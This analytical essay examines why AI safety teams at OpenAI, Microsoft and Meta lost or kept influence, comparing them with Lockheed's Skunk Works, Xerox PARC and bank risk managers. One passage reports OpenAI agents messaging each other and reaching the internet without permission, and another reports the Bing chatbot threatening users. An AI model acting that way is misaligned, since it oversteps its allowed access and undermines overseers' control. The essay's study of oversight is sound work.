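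In his new post, Achiam studied how AI would change society. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he mentioned one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, and listed subjects such as international security and the effects of letting AI models think for longer. In May 2026 he testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial, where he was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). His testimony makes it less likely that OpenAI had moved him to punish dissent, although he was still an employee when he testified.

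Achiam announced in July that he was leaving. The Chinese journalist Lü Qian reported in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (2026) that he gave no specific reason and that OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him. Lü also reported that, according to OpenAI, the old team's former members still did similar work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) placed his exit among a wave of departures that included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. With so many people leaving, it is hard to attribute any one exit to the company's attitude to safety.

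By then a team with overlapping duties was starting up. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced in *That Untravell'd World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that he would lead a small group at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. It would report to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and deal with catastrophic risk, public policy and the company's internal governance. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026) that Achiam and Ball would have a short handover. Twice in under two years, then, OpenAI gave similar questions to a new team with a new leader. Each new leader probably had to win executives' trust again, though nobody outside the company can measure what was lost.

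### Which explanation fits best?

The evidence that losing a sponsor hurt the team is mostly about timing. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power, and five of them dated the worst shortages to the months after he lost influence. But the team never received anything close to 20% even while he was there, so his departure can't explain the original shortage, though it may explain why it got worse.

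Sutskever had also helped fire the chief executive, who then came back. Executives might have treated his team worse than if he had retired, either from resentment or because they no longer trusted its leadership. No public evidence shows that they did, but this case does not let us separate the effect of his departure from the effect of his failed attempt to remove the chief executive. The team also lost sympathetic directors at the same time. Campbell testified that she had worried about the new board members, who did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

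An unenforceable pledge better explains the earlier shortage. The pledge had no agreed measure, no yearly minimum and no named person accountable for the result, so a manager could refuse a request without clearly breaking a promise. This doesn't explain why managers wanted to refuse, since companies keep plenty of vague promises when the people in charge still want to.

Competition for computing power gave OpenAI's executives a reason to turn down Superalignment's requests. The company was training new models and serving a fast-growing number of customers, and the same executives had other teams to supply. Leike's remark about products is consistent with this explanation. But Kahn's sources described only their own team, so we don't know whether OpenAI refused flex requests from all its research groups equally often, which would indicate a general shortage, or refused Superalignment more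 often because it had other priorities.

Executives may also have stopped believing in the research. Some outsiders doubted it from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and attention in 2023 but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing current models also fits a loss of interest in the team's approach. But Anthropic was willing to back much the same research almost at once, and no memo or testimony has emerged in which an OpenAI executive cites doubts about the plan as the reason for a refusal.

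The law professor Peter Salib (2024) concluded in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, arguing that Sutskever and Leike had no need to exaggerate the danger to stay relevant because they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. Even if views inside the company had changed, he thought OpenAI was irresponsible to drop the team ten months after calling its work vital.

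Salib's argument is good evidence that the two leaders were sincere, but weaker evidence about everyone else. He claimed they would have left only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work, but Sutskever had another obvious reason to leave, because he had tried and failed to remove his boss. Executives could also have believed in the danger but doubted this particular plan.

Several of these causes probably combined. Computing power was scarce, the pledge was too vague to protect the team's share, and after November 2023 nobody on the team had the standing to make up for that. Doubts about the research may also have contributed, but this cause has the least direct evidence.

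### Why a personal promise is fragile

Suppose the chief scientist of Corvane promises its alignment researchers a fifth of the company's chips. Every quarter the researchers ask for their share, and the executive who divides up the chips knows that refusing will mean an argument with the chief scientist. Then the chief scientist leaves. Nobody cancels the promise, but refusing is now easy, and product groups with launch dates want the same chips. The researchers' share shrinks each quarter without anyone having to announce a cut.

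Now suppose that Corvane's board had approved 2,000 chips for alignment research until the end of 2028, with quarterly reports on their use, and that only the board could reduce the number. When the chief scientist leaves, the researchers keep their chips unless someone argues openly for a cut and persuades the board. The budget is safer because the researchers no longer have to win the argument every three months, as they did under the promise.

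A rule about releases also protects a team. If Corvane can't launch a model until someone has tested whether it helps intruders, the launch manager has a reason to keep people who can run that test. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) gives a possible example. In its account, which OpenAI disputes, the company dissolved its Preparedness team but passed the team's duties to other groups. Superalignment had no such protection. OpenAI had set it up alongside its work on the safety of current models, to study systems that did not yet exist, so no product launch had to wait for its results.

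Written powers can also fail. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, which is about as strong as a formal power gets, and this power did not depend on any one director. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the employees sided with him and he soon got his job back. McCauley, who had voted to remove him, then resigned from the board.

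## Should a safety team stand apart or sit inside research and product?

Budgets and written rules can protect a safety team, but a company also has to decide where in the organization to put it. A separate team can work on problems that other teams would rather ignore, but those teams may stop sharing information with it. A team inside a research or product department hears about plans early, but it works for a manager who has a launch date to meet. Companies have long faced the same choice about where to put teams working on new inventions.

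### Lockheed's original Skunk Works

In 1943 the aircraft maker Lockheed promised the US Army Air Forces a prototype jet fighter within 180 days. Kelly Johnson, a Lockheed engineer, took a small group of designers and mechanics out of their departments, housed them in makeshift quarters, and finished the XP-80 in 143 days. Staff nicknamed the group the Skunk Works. A skunkworks is now any small unit that a company sets apart from its normal structure and rules so it can work on something the main organization would delay or cancel.

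Johnson later summed up his method in 14 rules. A company that follows them keeps the number of people connected with a project extremely low, requires few reports, makes design changes easy and keeps outsiders away. Under the first rule, the manager has almost complete control of the program and reports to a division president or higher.

Johnson had that kind of access from the start. In his memoir he describes pestering Robert Gross, Lockheed's president, and Hall Hibbard, its chief engineer, to let designers and shop workers develop aircraft together without going through other departments. His independence from middle management depended on support from the top. He also had the military and later the CIA waiting and paying for his planes, while a safety team that recommends a delay usually has no customer asking for one.

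A skunkworks is closer to practical work than its reputation suggests. Johnson kept designers near the people building the aircraft, and one of his rules was that a contractor must flight-test its own product or it will soon lose the ability to design others. Several other rules reduce inspection and paperwork. At an AI company, the people building the next model would gain most from freedom of that kind, and they might well want to be free of the safety team too.

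A skunkworks is therefore a reasonable setup for long-range safety research, such as the Superalignment team's, but a poor one for testing a model that is about to launch. Testers need the model, its training records, and the engineers who might know why it behaves oddly.

### What Xerox did with its own inventions

Separate units often have trouble getting the rest of the company to use their work. Xerox, which made copiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, thousands of miles from its main engineering base in New York State. By 1973 the researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Xerox did not sell an office computer based on this work until 1981, at more than $16,000 each. Apple, whose staff had visited PARC in 1979, did far better with similar ideas. In *Fumbling the Future* (1988), Douglas Smith and Robert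 Alexander blamed Xerox's management for failing to turn the research into a business.

That account leaves out the laser printer, which PARC also developed. Michael Hiltzik argues in *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) that the printer alone repaid what Xerox had spent on the center many times over. The printer suited a company that already sold copiers, whereas the Alto needed a new kind of business. Both inventions came from the same remote laboratory, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

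Safety work probably divides in a similar way. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking clearly belongs in a product. It is less clear who outside the safety team should act on a finding that models may learn to hide their intentions, so a company that wants to use the finding has to give someone that job.

### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

The best-known comparison of organizational designs is *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), by the management researchers Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman. They studied 35 attempts by established businesses to launch a breakthrough product or service, and grouped them by which of four designs they used.

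| Design | How the company organized the work | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Existing departments did it | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team | Staff from several departments worked together, outside the usual management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | A separate unit worked outside both the organization and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | A separate unit had its own staff and methods, but its head belonged to the existing senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

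One of their examples is *USA Today*. Its president, Tom Curley, first let the paper's website operate almost independently, but the site struggled to get resources from the print side. He later kept the website separate but brought its leader into daily editorial meetings with the heads of print and television, and tied executives' bonuses to the results of all three. Reporters and web staff still worked in their own ways, but their managers had to cooperate.

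The success rates come from only a few dozen cases, and O'Reilly and Tushman had been promoting the ambidextrous design since the 1990s. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a team's structure from the effect of senior backing. "Unsupported" teams lacked that backing by definition, so their failures may show only that new ventures need a sponsor. Success meant launching something new, so a safety team that correctly advised against a launch would count as a failure.

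Still, the study suggests that a safety team might not have to choose between standing apart and sitting inside. It could have its own staff, methods and budget while its head takes part in the decisions of the executives who run research and product.

Even a partly autonomous team has to keep defending its autonomy. For *How successful innovation teams develop creative spaces within organisations*, Garcia-Lorenzo and Whitelaw (2025) observed six projects for three years at a 60,000-employee technology company they call MultiTech. In 2015 the company had set up a partly autonomous innovation unit with mixed funding and freedom to explore new markets. The unit's teams still faced rigid processes and demands for quick returns, and repeatedly had to win back their freedom.

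One team working on drone control in civil aviation wanted to explore the market instead of writing the technology plan that managers had requested. It got permission by promising a report in six months, and its leader called the plan "a bit of smoke and mirrors". When the team's cheap, high-volume product no longer fitted the company's business, it tied its work to a new corporate program on outside partnerships, and later to the company's interest in data services. A project on power generation ended when its business area changed priorities.

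Garcia-Lorenzo and Whitelaw regard this repeated adjustment as a skill, which it probably is for an innovation team. It is also a danger for a safety team, because a team that survives by fitting its work to each new strategy may stop studying the risks that the strategy creates. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, but it shows that formal partial autonomy did not protect a project whose work had stopped suiting the business.

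### OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a replacement, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). OpenAI split its safety work among three groups: Superalignment; Safety Systems, which dealt with safe deployment; and Preparedness, which assessed the safety of the underlying models. It announced Preparedness in October and put Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, in charge.

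Mądry led Preparedness for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another research job, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that the move was alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI "with a safety-focused role who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it describes a team whose influence depended on its leader's personal standing.

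Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. In April 2025, Candela announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the company's safety framework. The spokesperson also said several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that OpenAI had brought all safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired at the time.

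So OpenAI had already spread the team's work around more than a year before reports that the team had closed. It then decided it wanted a head of Preparedness after all. Altman advertised the job in December 2025, and Dylan Scandinaro took it early in 2026 but no longer held it by mid-August. OpenAI had appointed three heads in under three years, and none lasted a full year.

### The merger of July 2026

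OpenAI put Mia Glaese, already its vice president of research and head of alignment, in charge of both safety and research. Maxwell Zeff first reported this in Wired after seeing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Heidecke, the departing head of safety, had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had led Safety Systems since 2024. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese.

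The practical reason given in Chen's memo was that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and releasing them sooner after training, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. Chen probably would not have needed another merger if the earlier one had fully solved the coordination problem, though the earlier arrangement could have been adequate until releases sped up.

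No public account gives Heidecke's own reasons for leaving. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* joked about the turnover in the job, but it also offered a generous reading, that the points where a young industry needs safety checks keep moving. A less generous reading is that OpenAI was cutting back its procedures to launch faster, though the article conceded that there was no direct evidence for this. Glaese's background also complicates the less generous reading, because the research executive OpenAI put over safety already led alignment, a kind of safety research.

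### What is disputed about Preparedness, and what is not

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that Preparedness had ended and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining before its planned stock market listing.

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team, saying it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Engadget accepted this in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologized for its earlier version, and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as the team's head. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, according to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed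 catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The two sides agree that specialist leaders handle separate kinds of risk and that the work continues, and neither names a successor to Scandinaro. They disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. The effect on staffing is also unclear. Engadget wrote of staff cuts, but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI has not published a headcount that would settle the question.

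Constantin thought the important change was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI could answer that Jain does. But Jain also runs the rest of the company's safety work, and only a month earlier she was an interim appointee. Agarwal, who had run safety governance in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios. Between early July and mid-August, OpenAI lost or moved three people who at various times had a broad view of its risks.

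Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganization as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Executives at other companies had given much the same reason for breaking up their own safety teams.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton described its end in Platformer in March 2023. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other parts of the company, leaving about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.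 In a recording that Platformer obtained, he said the team was not going away but evolving, with more of the work moving into individual product groups. Microsoft eliminated the remaining team five months later.

Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people doing responsible-AI work in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, the central group that writes the rules. Former members of Ethics and Society said their job had been different, because product staff often did not know how the office's principles applied to their designs and the team had shown them.

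In February 2023, between the two cuts, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some users and declared love to a reporter. Within days, the company limited the length of conversations. No public evidence shows that a larger team of 30 people would have caught the problem, or that managers would have delayed the release if it had.

Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI to set policy and review sensitive uses, while specialists in engineering and research groups did much of the daily work. Microsoft's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. This is much closer to integration than to abandonment, although such headcounts depend on whom a company includes.

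Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI, and that the staff would be closer to product development and would still support responsible AI work across the company. Press reports said that earlier layoffs had already weakened the team, and that even as a separate team it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before putting its ideas into practice.

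Meta later planned to give product groups a larger role in risk review. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product staff would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. These reviews cover product changes on services such as Instagram, so they do not directly continue the Responsible AI team's research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) assigns release decisions for the company's most capable models to a leadership team, which first hears from researchers, product staff and other reviewers.

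Google gave the same reason in April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved responsible-AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind so that they would be closer to where the company builds its models. Many companies give this explanation, and a company would give it whether it wanted safety staff to have more influence or wanted fewer of them, so the explanation alone is poor evidence of what happened next.

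### The case for integration

The best argument for integration is that it saves time. Suppose Corvane's testers need three weeks to examine a finished model. That is a modest delay if the company releases a model every six months, but if it releases one every six weeks, the review takes up half the cycle and managers will look for ways to skip it. Testers who work with the training team can start on early snapshots and have most of their results before the model is finished. Chen's memo describes just this kind of acceleration.

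Integrated testers can also use the same code as the people training the model. They can add a test to the training system so that it runs automatically, without asking for a copy of the model each time. They know which results are surprising because they know what the researchers were trying to do. Researchers can also fix a problem early, before it becomes harder to fix.

Poor communication between groups can be dangerous too. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw AI agents posting messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission, and that the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. This failure is an example of what Chen said he wanted to fix. The merger didn't cause it, since the warning came before the merger.

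Critics of integration can accept all of this and still object that earlier access doesn't help if the person receiving the warning is also responsible for the launch date. A tester inside the training group may see a problem in March and be told through June that the team will deal with it later. Testers also pick up their colleagues' habits. Someone who helped choose the training method may find it hard to conclude that it has produced a dangerous model, even without pressure from anyone.

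The strength of this objection depends on who settles disagreements. An embedded tester whose manager makes the final decision is in effect an adviser to the product team. She can keep her independence and most of the advantages of early access if she can take a finding past her manager to someone with no stake in the launch date.

### The case for separation

A separate team can say that a model is too dangerous without criticizing its own work. Its manager also judges members on whether they find dangers, so an unwelcome result may help their careers.

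The other main argument concerns risks that combine. Suppose Corvane's cybersecurity lead finds that the new model can break into a hospital's network, but only after ten days of continuous effort. She rates the risk as moderate because few attackers would supervise a model for so long. Meanwhile, the lead for autonomous behavior finds that the model can work unattended for two weeks. He rates that as moderate too, because the tasks in his test were harmless. Each lead has applied the rules correctly, but their results together mean the model can attack a hospital by itself. To notice this, someone has to read both reports and have time to think about them.

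A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete in 2025 about a related problem. Safety procedures at the company were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell "what we had promised", whether OpenAI had done it, or who was working on it. This is again one anonymous account. But someone responsible for all the safety procedures could have answered those questions, and Preparedness had just lost its leader at that time.

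Defenders of integration can reply that a separate team's picture may be complete but out of date, because the team depends on other departments for information. Those departments can be slow to supply it, especially if earlier findings caused trouble. All four unsupported teams in O'Reilly and Tushman's comparison failed, and an isolated safety team could also fail if nobody is obliged to use its reports, however careful they are. One executive with a small staff could maintain the whole picture instead, if combining the results is a real part of the job and not an extra duty.

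On balance, splitting the work by function seems best. The people who test models and build safeguards should work close to research, where they can see a model early. The overall risk should be judged by someone who has a separate budget, is not responsible for the launch, and meets regularly with the executives who are responsible for it. This resembles the ambidextrous design, though the evidence for that design comes from new products. Long-range research can be more separate if it has a senior sponsor and a budget that will continue after the sponsor leaves.

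OpenAI's structure after July 2026 clearly has the first of these elements. It is less clear whether it has independent overall judgment, because the head of safety reports to an executive who also runs research. The powers of the Safety Advisory Group and the board could make up for this, depending on how they work in practice.

### How to tell integration from dissolution

An announcement can't show which of the two has happened, but several later signs can, the simplest being when safety staff first test a model. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview gave dates and described the review before internal use. If OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta published similar details for successive models, earlier first tests after a reorganization would be good evidence of integration. If testers still received a nearly finished model, the reorganization would have changed little except the reporting line.

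What the former team members are doing a year later also matters. A few weeks is too soon to judge, as Microsoft's case shows. The company told its Ethics and Society team that its work was moving into product groups, then closed the rest of the team five months later. If someone who tested for biological risks every day now does so one day a week, the company has not integrated that work. Companies could publish the number of full-time staff on each kind of risk, using the same definitions before and after a reorganization.

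Outsiders can more easily follow whether the tests themselves continue. After a reorganization, system cards should still cover the same dangers, with tests at least as demanding, and explain any omission. A category that disappears without explanation probably has no owner. A named person should also sign the overall assessment, and if that person leaves, a successor should take over without a gap of several months.

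The most convincing sign that embedded safety staff have influence would be a decision against the managers who wanted to launch, with records showing that the safety staff raised the problem and someone outside the launch team backed them. A run of smooth launches would be much weaker evidence, because testers might be catching problems early or might have stopped reporting them.

OpenAI has produced some evidence of this kind since the merger. Under its new monitoring system, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.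 A working integration should produce these practices. But they followed the Hugging Face breach, which would have led to more caution under almost any structure, so they can't yet be credited to the merger. A better test will come when, after a quiet period, OpenAI has a commercially important model, a close competitor and a safety result that is bad but not alarming enough to make the news.

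## How do specialists gain or lose influence without authority?

Most safety staff can only advise, wherever they sit in the company. They can't move a launch date or stop a training run, so they depend on engineers and managers who don't report to them. Researchers have studied people in this position at several kinds of companies. Those at technology companies mostly struggled, while some at banks and other firms did surprisingly well.

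### Colleagues who agree and launch anyway

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about AI ethics work inside technology companies. Most worked or had worked in responsible AI, and four worked in machine learning without a responsible AI role. Hostility was not the interviewees' main problem. One, whom the study calls Kate, said everyone she approached was happy to help.

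Support for the ethics workers weakened when following their advice would take time. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but there was "pressure to get this thing out". Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, so ethics workers who wanted a fairness test or a better dataset often had to persuade one to pay for it from the project's budget. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team if it got in the way of someone's launch. These teams had experts but lacked what Witte called a power promotor.

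Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, acting on even a good suggestion meant rushed work. Gabriel thought that starting the conversation earlier would prevent most of the resulting anger, but he also wondered why teams kept coming so late.

Measurement was another difficulty because the companies managed their teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, which ethics work rarely changed. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find it.

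Some engineers wanted to comply but didn't know how. When ethics workers gave them software for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they needed, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

Reorganizations did less obvious damage to specialists' influence by making what they knew about product teams outdated. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, used to find out whom a product team listened to and make sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Learning this about a team takes months, and James had three bosses in three months. Even a merger that moves safety staff closer to research can therefore reduce their influence for a while, because they have to relearn whom to talk to.

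Some managers had hardly noticed the ethics teams. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company.

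Most of these accounts come from people explaining why their own advice failed, and a product manager might remember the same advice as vague or impractical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews also predate the first published safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With such a threshold, a tester can answer an engineer who asks what score the model needs.

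### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues attribute their findings to decoupling, an idea that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in 1977. Organizations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, and daily work may continue much as before. For example, a school principal can announce a new teaching method but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers use it.

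Decoupling can mean a gap between policy and practice, or between practice and the result the policy was meant to bring. Suppose Corvane promises that its testers will examine every model, but launch managers skip this when they are busy. One leaked email could expose that gap. Now suppose the testers do examine every model, asking it the same 300 questions each time and filing the score. Corvane has kept its promise, but nobody has ever checked whether a good score means that fewer people get hurt.

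The management scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that gaps between carrying out a policy and achieving its purpose were becoming more common. Outsiders now treat failure to follow a policy as a moral failure, so organizations carry their policies out, but it is much harder to check whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expected such gaps particularly where results are hard to measure. Results are hard to measure in AI safety because the worst outcomes it tries to prevent have not happened.

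Specialists can lose influence even when nobody at the company is cynical. Ethics workers did get some changes made, so Ali and colleagues think it is too simple to accuse companies of "ethics washing", as critics often do, meaning that they exaggerate their concern for ethics to protect their reputation. The workers' success depended on who was on the product team and how well they got along with them, so the same problem might be fixed in one product and ignored in another.

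*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, identifies three beliefs that conflict with ethics work in Silicon Valley: technological solutionism (the belief that problems have technical fixes), meritocracy and market fundamentalism. Each affects which advice sounds reasonable. A filter sounds better than a warning to people who think every problem has a technical fix, and outside review seems unnecessary to people who think the best engineers already work on the product. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, and none of these beliefs would make that advice easy to accept.

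Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), after interviewing 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. Companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad press, and judged staff by measures that did not capture responsible-AI work. The two studies' agreement is useful, but both drew on much the same profession and probably miss what that profession overlooks.

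### Why one bank's risk managers mattered more

Like AI safety teams, bank risk managers tell colleagues things they would rather not hear. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed the risk managers of two British banks for five years. Their shorter article for managers calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialty.

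Earlier accounting research explained differences in specialists' influence by reporting lines and personal connections. Hall and colleagues thought this left out toolmaking, their term for how specialists build and adapt the measures, reports and tests they use to reach decision makers. For example, executives can use a good risk report in meetings to which the risk manager who wrote it wasn't invited.

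Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) report in *How experts gain influence* that Saxon's group kept looking, inside and outside the bank, for important issues where a risk manager might have something to add. It then built tools for those issues, including a quarterly risk report. The group incorporated business managers' insights but kept control of the tools' design and use, and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's group was good at only some of these things.

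A blog summary of the research, Silverhill Writers' *Do they look to you?* (2013), gives more detail but doesn't identify which bank it came from. One risk group sent division heads early drafts of the templates it wanted them to use for scenario planning. The division heads discussed the drafts with their senior staff, sent back comments, and could see the effect in the final version. A quarterly report drew on complex models, but the chief risk officer kept the jargon out and opened it with three or four pages of "traffic light" ratings.

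Both practices fit the description of Saxon, and both would probably help. A manager who has helped choose the questions will find it harder to dismiss the answers. The risk group's control over the design matters just as much, because managers might otherwise remove awkward questions. At Corvane, the testers could ask product managers which kinds of misuse worry them and how they want to see the results, but should not let them choose the passing score.

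Simple ratings have a cost as well, because two amber lights can hide a serious danger that appears only when the risks combine.

The comparison covers only two banks, and Saxon's executives may simply have been more willing to listen. Mikes and colleagues accept that an expert's role has to fit the company's strategy and structure. Their comparison also explains influence rather than losses, so it doesn't show which bank was safer.

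### Compliance work and business partnership

In a wider study, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes, one of the three researchers, compared the chief risk officers of 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007. She contrasted "compliance champions", who keep up with regulations and look after the bank's risk policies, with "business partners", who take part in the bank's main decisions.

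Eight of the 15 bank risk officers were closely involved in strategy. Four of them ran elaborate models and had tied these to how the bank measured the performance of its businesses. The other four used simpler models and relied on decades of experience, acting as devil's advocates when executives presented their plans. A ninth had advanced models but comparatively little say in strategy, and the remaining six were mostly busy with compliance. In this small sample, sophisticated measurement was neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. Building a better benchmark may therefore not help a safety team that is being ignored.

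Regulators had given all these officers some authority, but several worried about leaning on a "regulatory crutch". Large compliance projects could create a bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk. Mikes also warned that a risk department that concentrates on advising the business may become worse at policing it. Her interviews ended just before the financial crisis, and she declined to guess which approach would cope better with it.

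*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) compared risk staff at two banks, which it calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Fraser's risk staff measured more and more kinds of risk and combined the results into overall figures. This seemed better at establishing them as a distinct, independent group of experts, but it left them with little to contribute on uncertainties they couldn't measure. Goethebank's risk staff kept their measurements basic, used scenarios and judgment for the rest, and deliberately left a blurred boundary between themselves and the business so that they could influence its decisions.

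Safety teams have a similar choice. They can build a complicated benchmark that only they understand, which gives them an area of expertise that is theirs alone, or a short demonstration that a product manager can run herself. The demonstration makes their work seem somewhat less mysterious, but the product manager is more likely to discuss it with her engineers.

### Two risk officers with almost no staff

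Formal rank mattered even less at two companies outside banking. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) follows a Canadian power utility and a toymaker, under the pseudonyms Electroworks and Magic Toys. Electroworks first hired four consulting firms, one after another. According to its later risk officer, each charged a quarter of a million dollars for a nice report that led to nothing.

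The company then gave the job to its head of internal audit, whom Mikes calls Robert Lewis. He and a team of two ran workshops in which managers voted anonymously on how bad a risk was, how likely it was and how well the company controlled it, then discussed the results and voted again until they agreed. Lewis kept the records away from his auditors. He wore different baseball caps to meetings to show whether he was there for audit or for risk management.

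The important step probably came next, when the risk team worked with the investment planning department to design templates that required engineers to rank their spending proposals by how much risk each would remove per dollar. Engineers now had to think about risk to get money. This made the tool part of something they already needed to do, an advantage that the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' interviews lacked.

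Both companies later moved their chief risk officer one or two levels further from the chief executive. Mikes reports that neither officer lost reach or influence, which is good evidence against judging a team by its reporting line alone. But the two officers asked for no extra powers and presented themselves as helpers, and it is less clear how much influence they would have kept if they had recommended canceling the year's biggest project.

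### Being hard to replace

David Hickson and four colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They argued that a department gains power when it copes with an uncertainty that matters to other departments, when nobody else could easily do so, and when its work is central. Work is central if many other departments depend on it, or if stopping it would quickly hurt the whole organization.

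A classic example is Michel Crozier's study of French tobacco factories, published in English in 1964. Machine breakdowns were almost the only unpredictable events in the factories, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. This gave them much more power than their rank suggested, and they protected it by not writing down how to make the repairs. In 1974, Hickson's group tested whether coping with uncertainty gives departments power. Across 28 departments in seven organizations, it was the best single predictor of power.

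The theory is about coping with uncertainty, but safety teams often create it. For example, Corvane's testers add uncertainty if they tell executives that a model might be dangerous but can't say how dangerous. Executives will probably value the testers' work more when it removes uncertainty by showing which requests are dangerous and which filter stops them, even when "we don't know" is the more accurate report.

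Making tools can also make specialists easier to replace. By 2004, engineers and executives at Electroworks had become so fluent in comparing risks and costs that they no longer needed the investment planning department to challenge their proposals. The company dissolved the department but continued to make these comparisons. Similarly, a safety team that automates its tests and teaches product staff to run them may have done excellent work and still made itself easier to cut.

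Crozier's maintenance workers kept their influence by hoarding what they knew, but an AI company isn't safe if only three people can test its models for dangerous abilities. A safety team can remain necessary without hoarding knowledge, because each new model can do things the old tests did not cover, and someone has to keep working out what to test next. This protects the team only if executives know that the old tests have become inadequate, and the team may be the only group able to tell them.

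### How learning from human feedback spread

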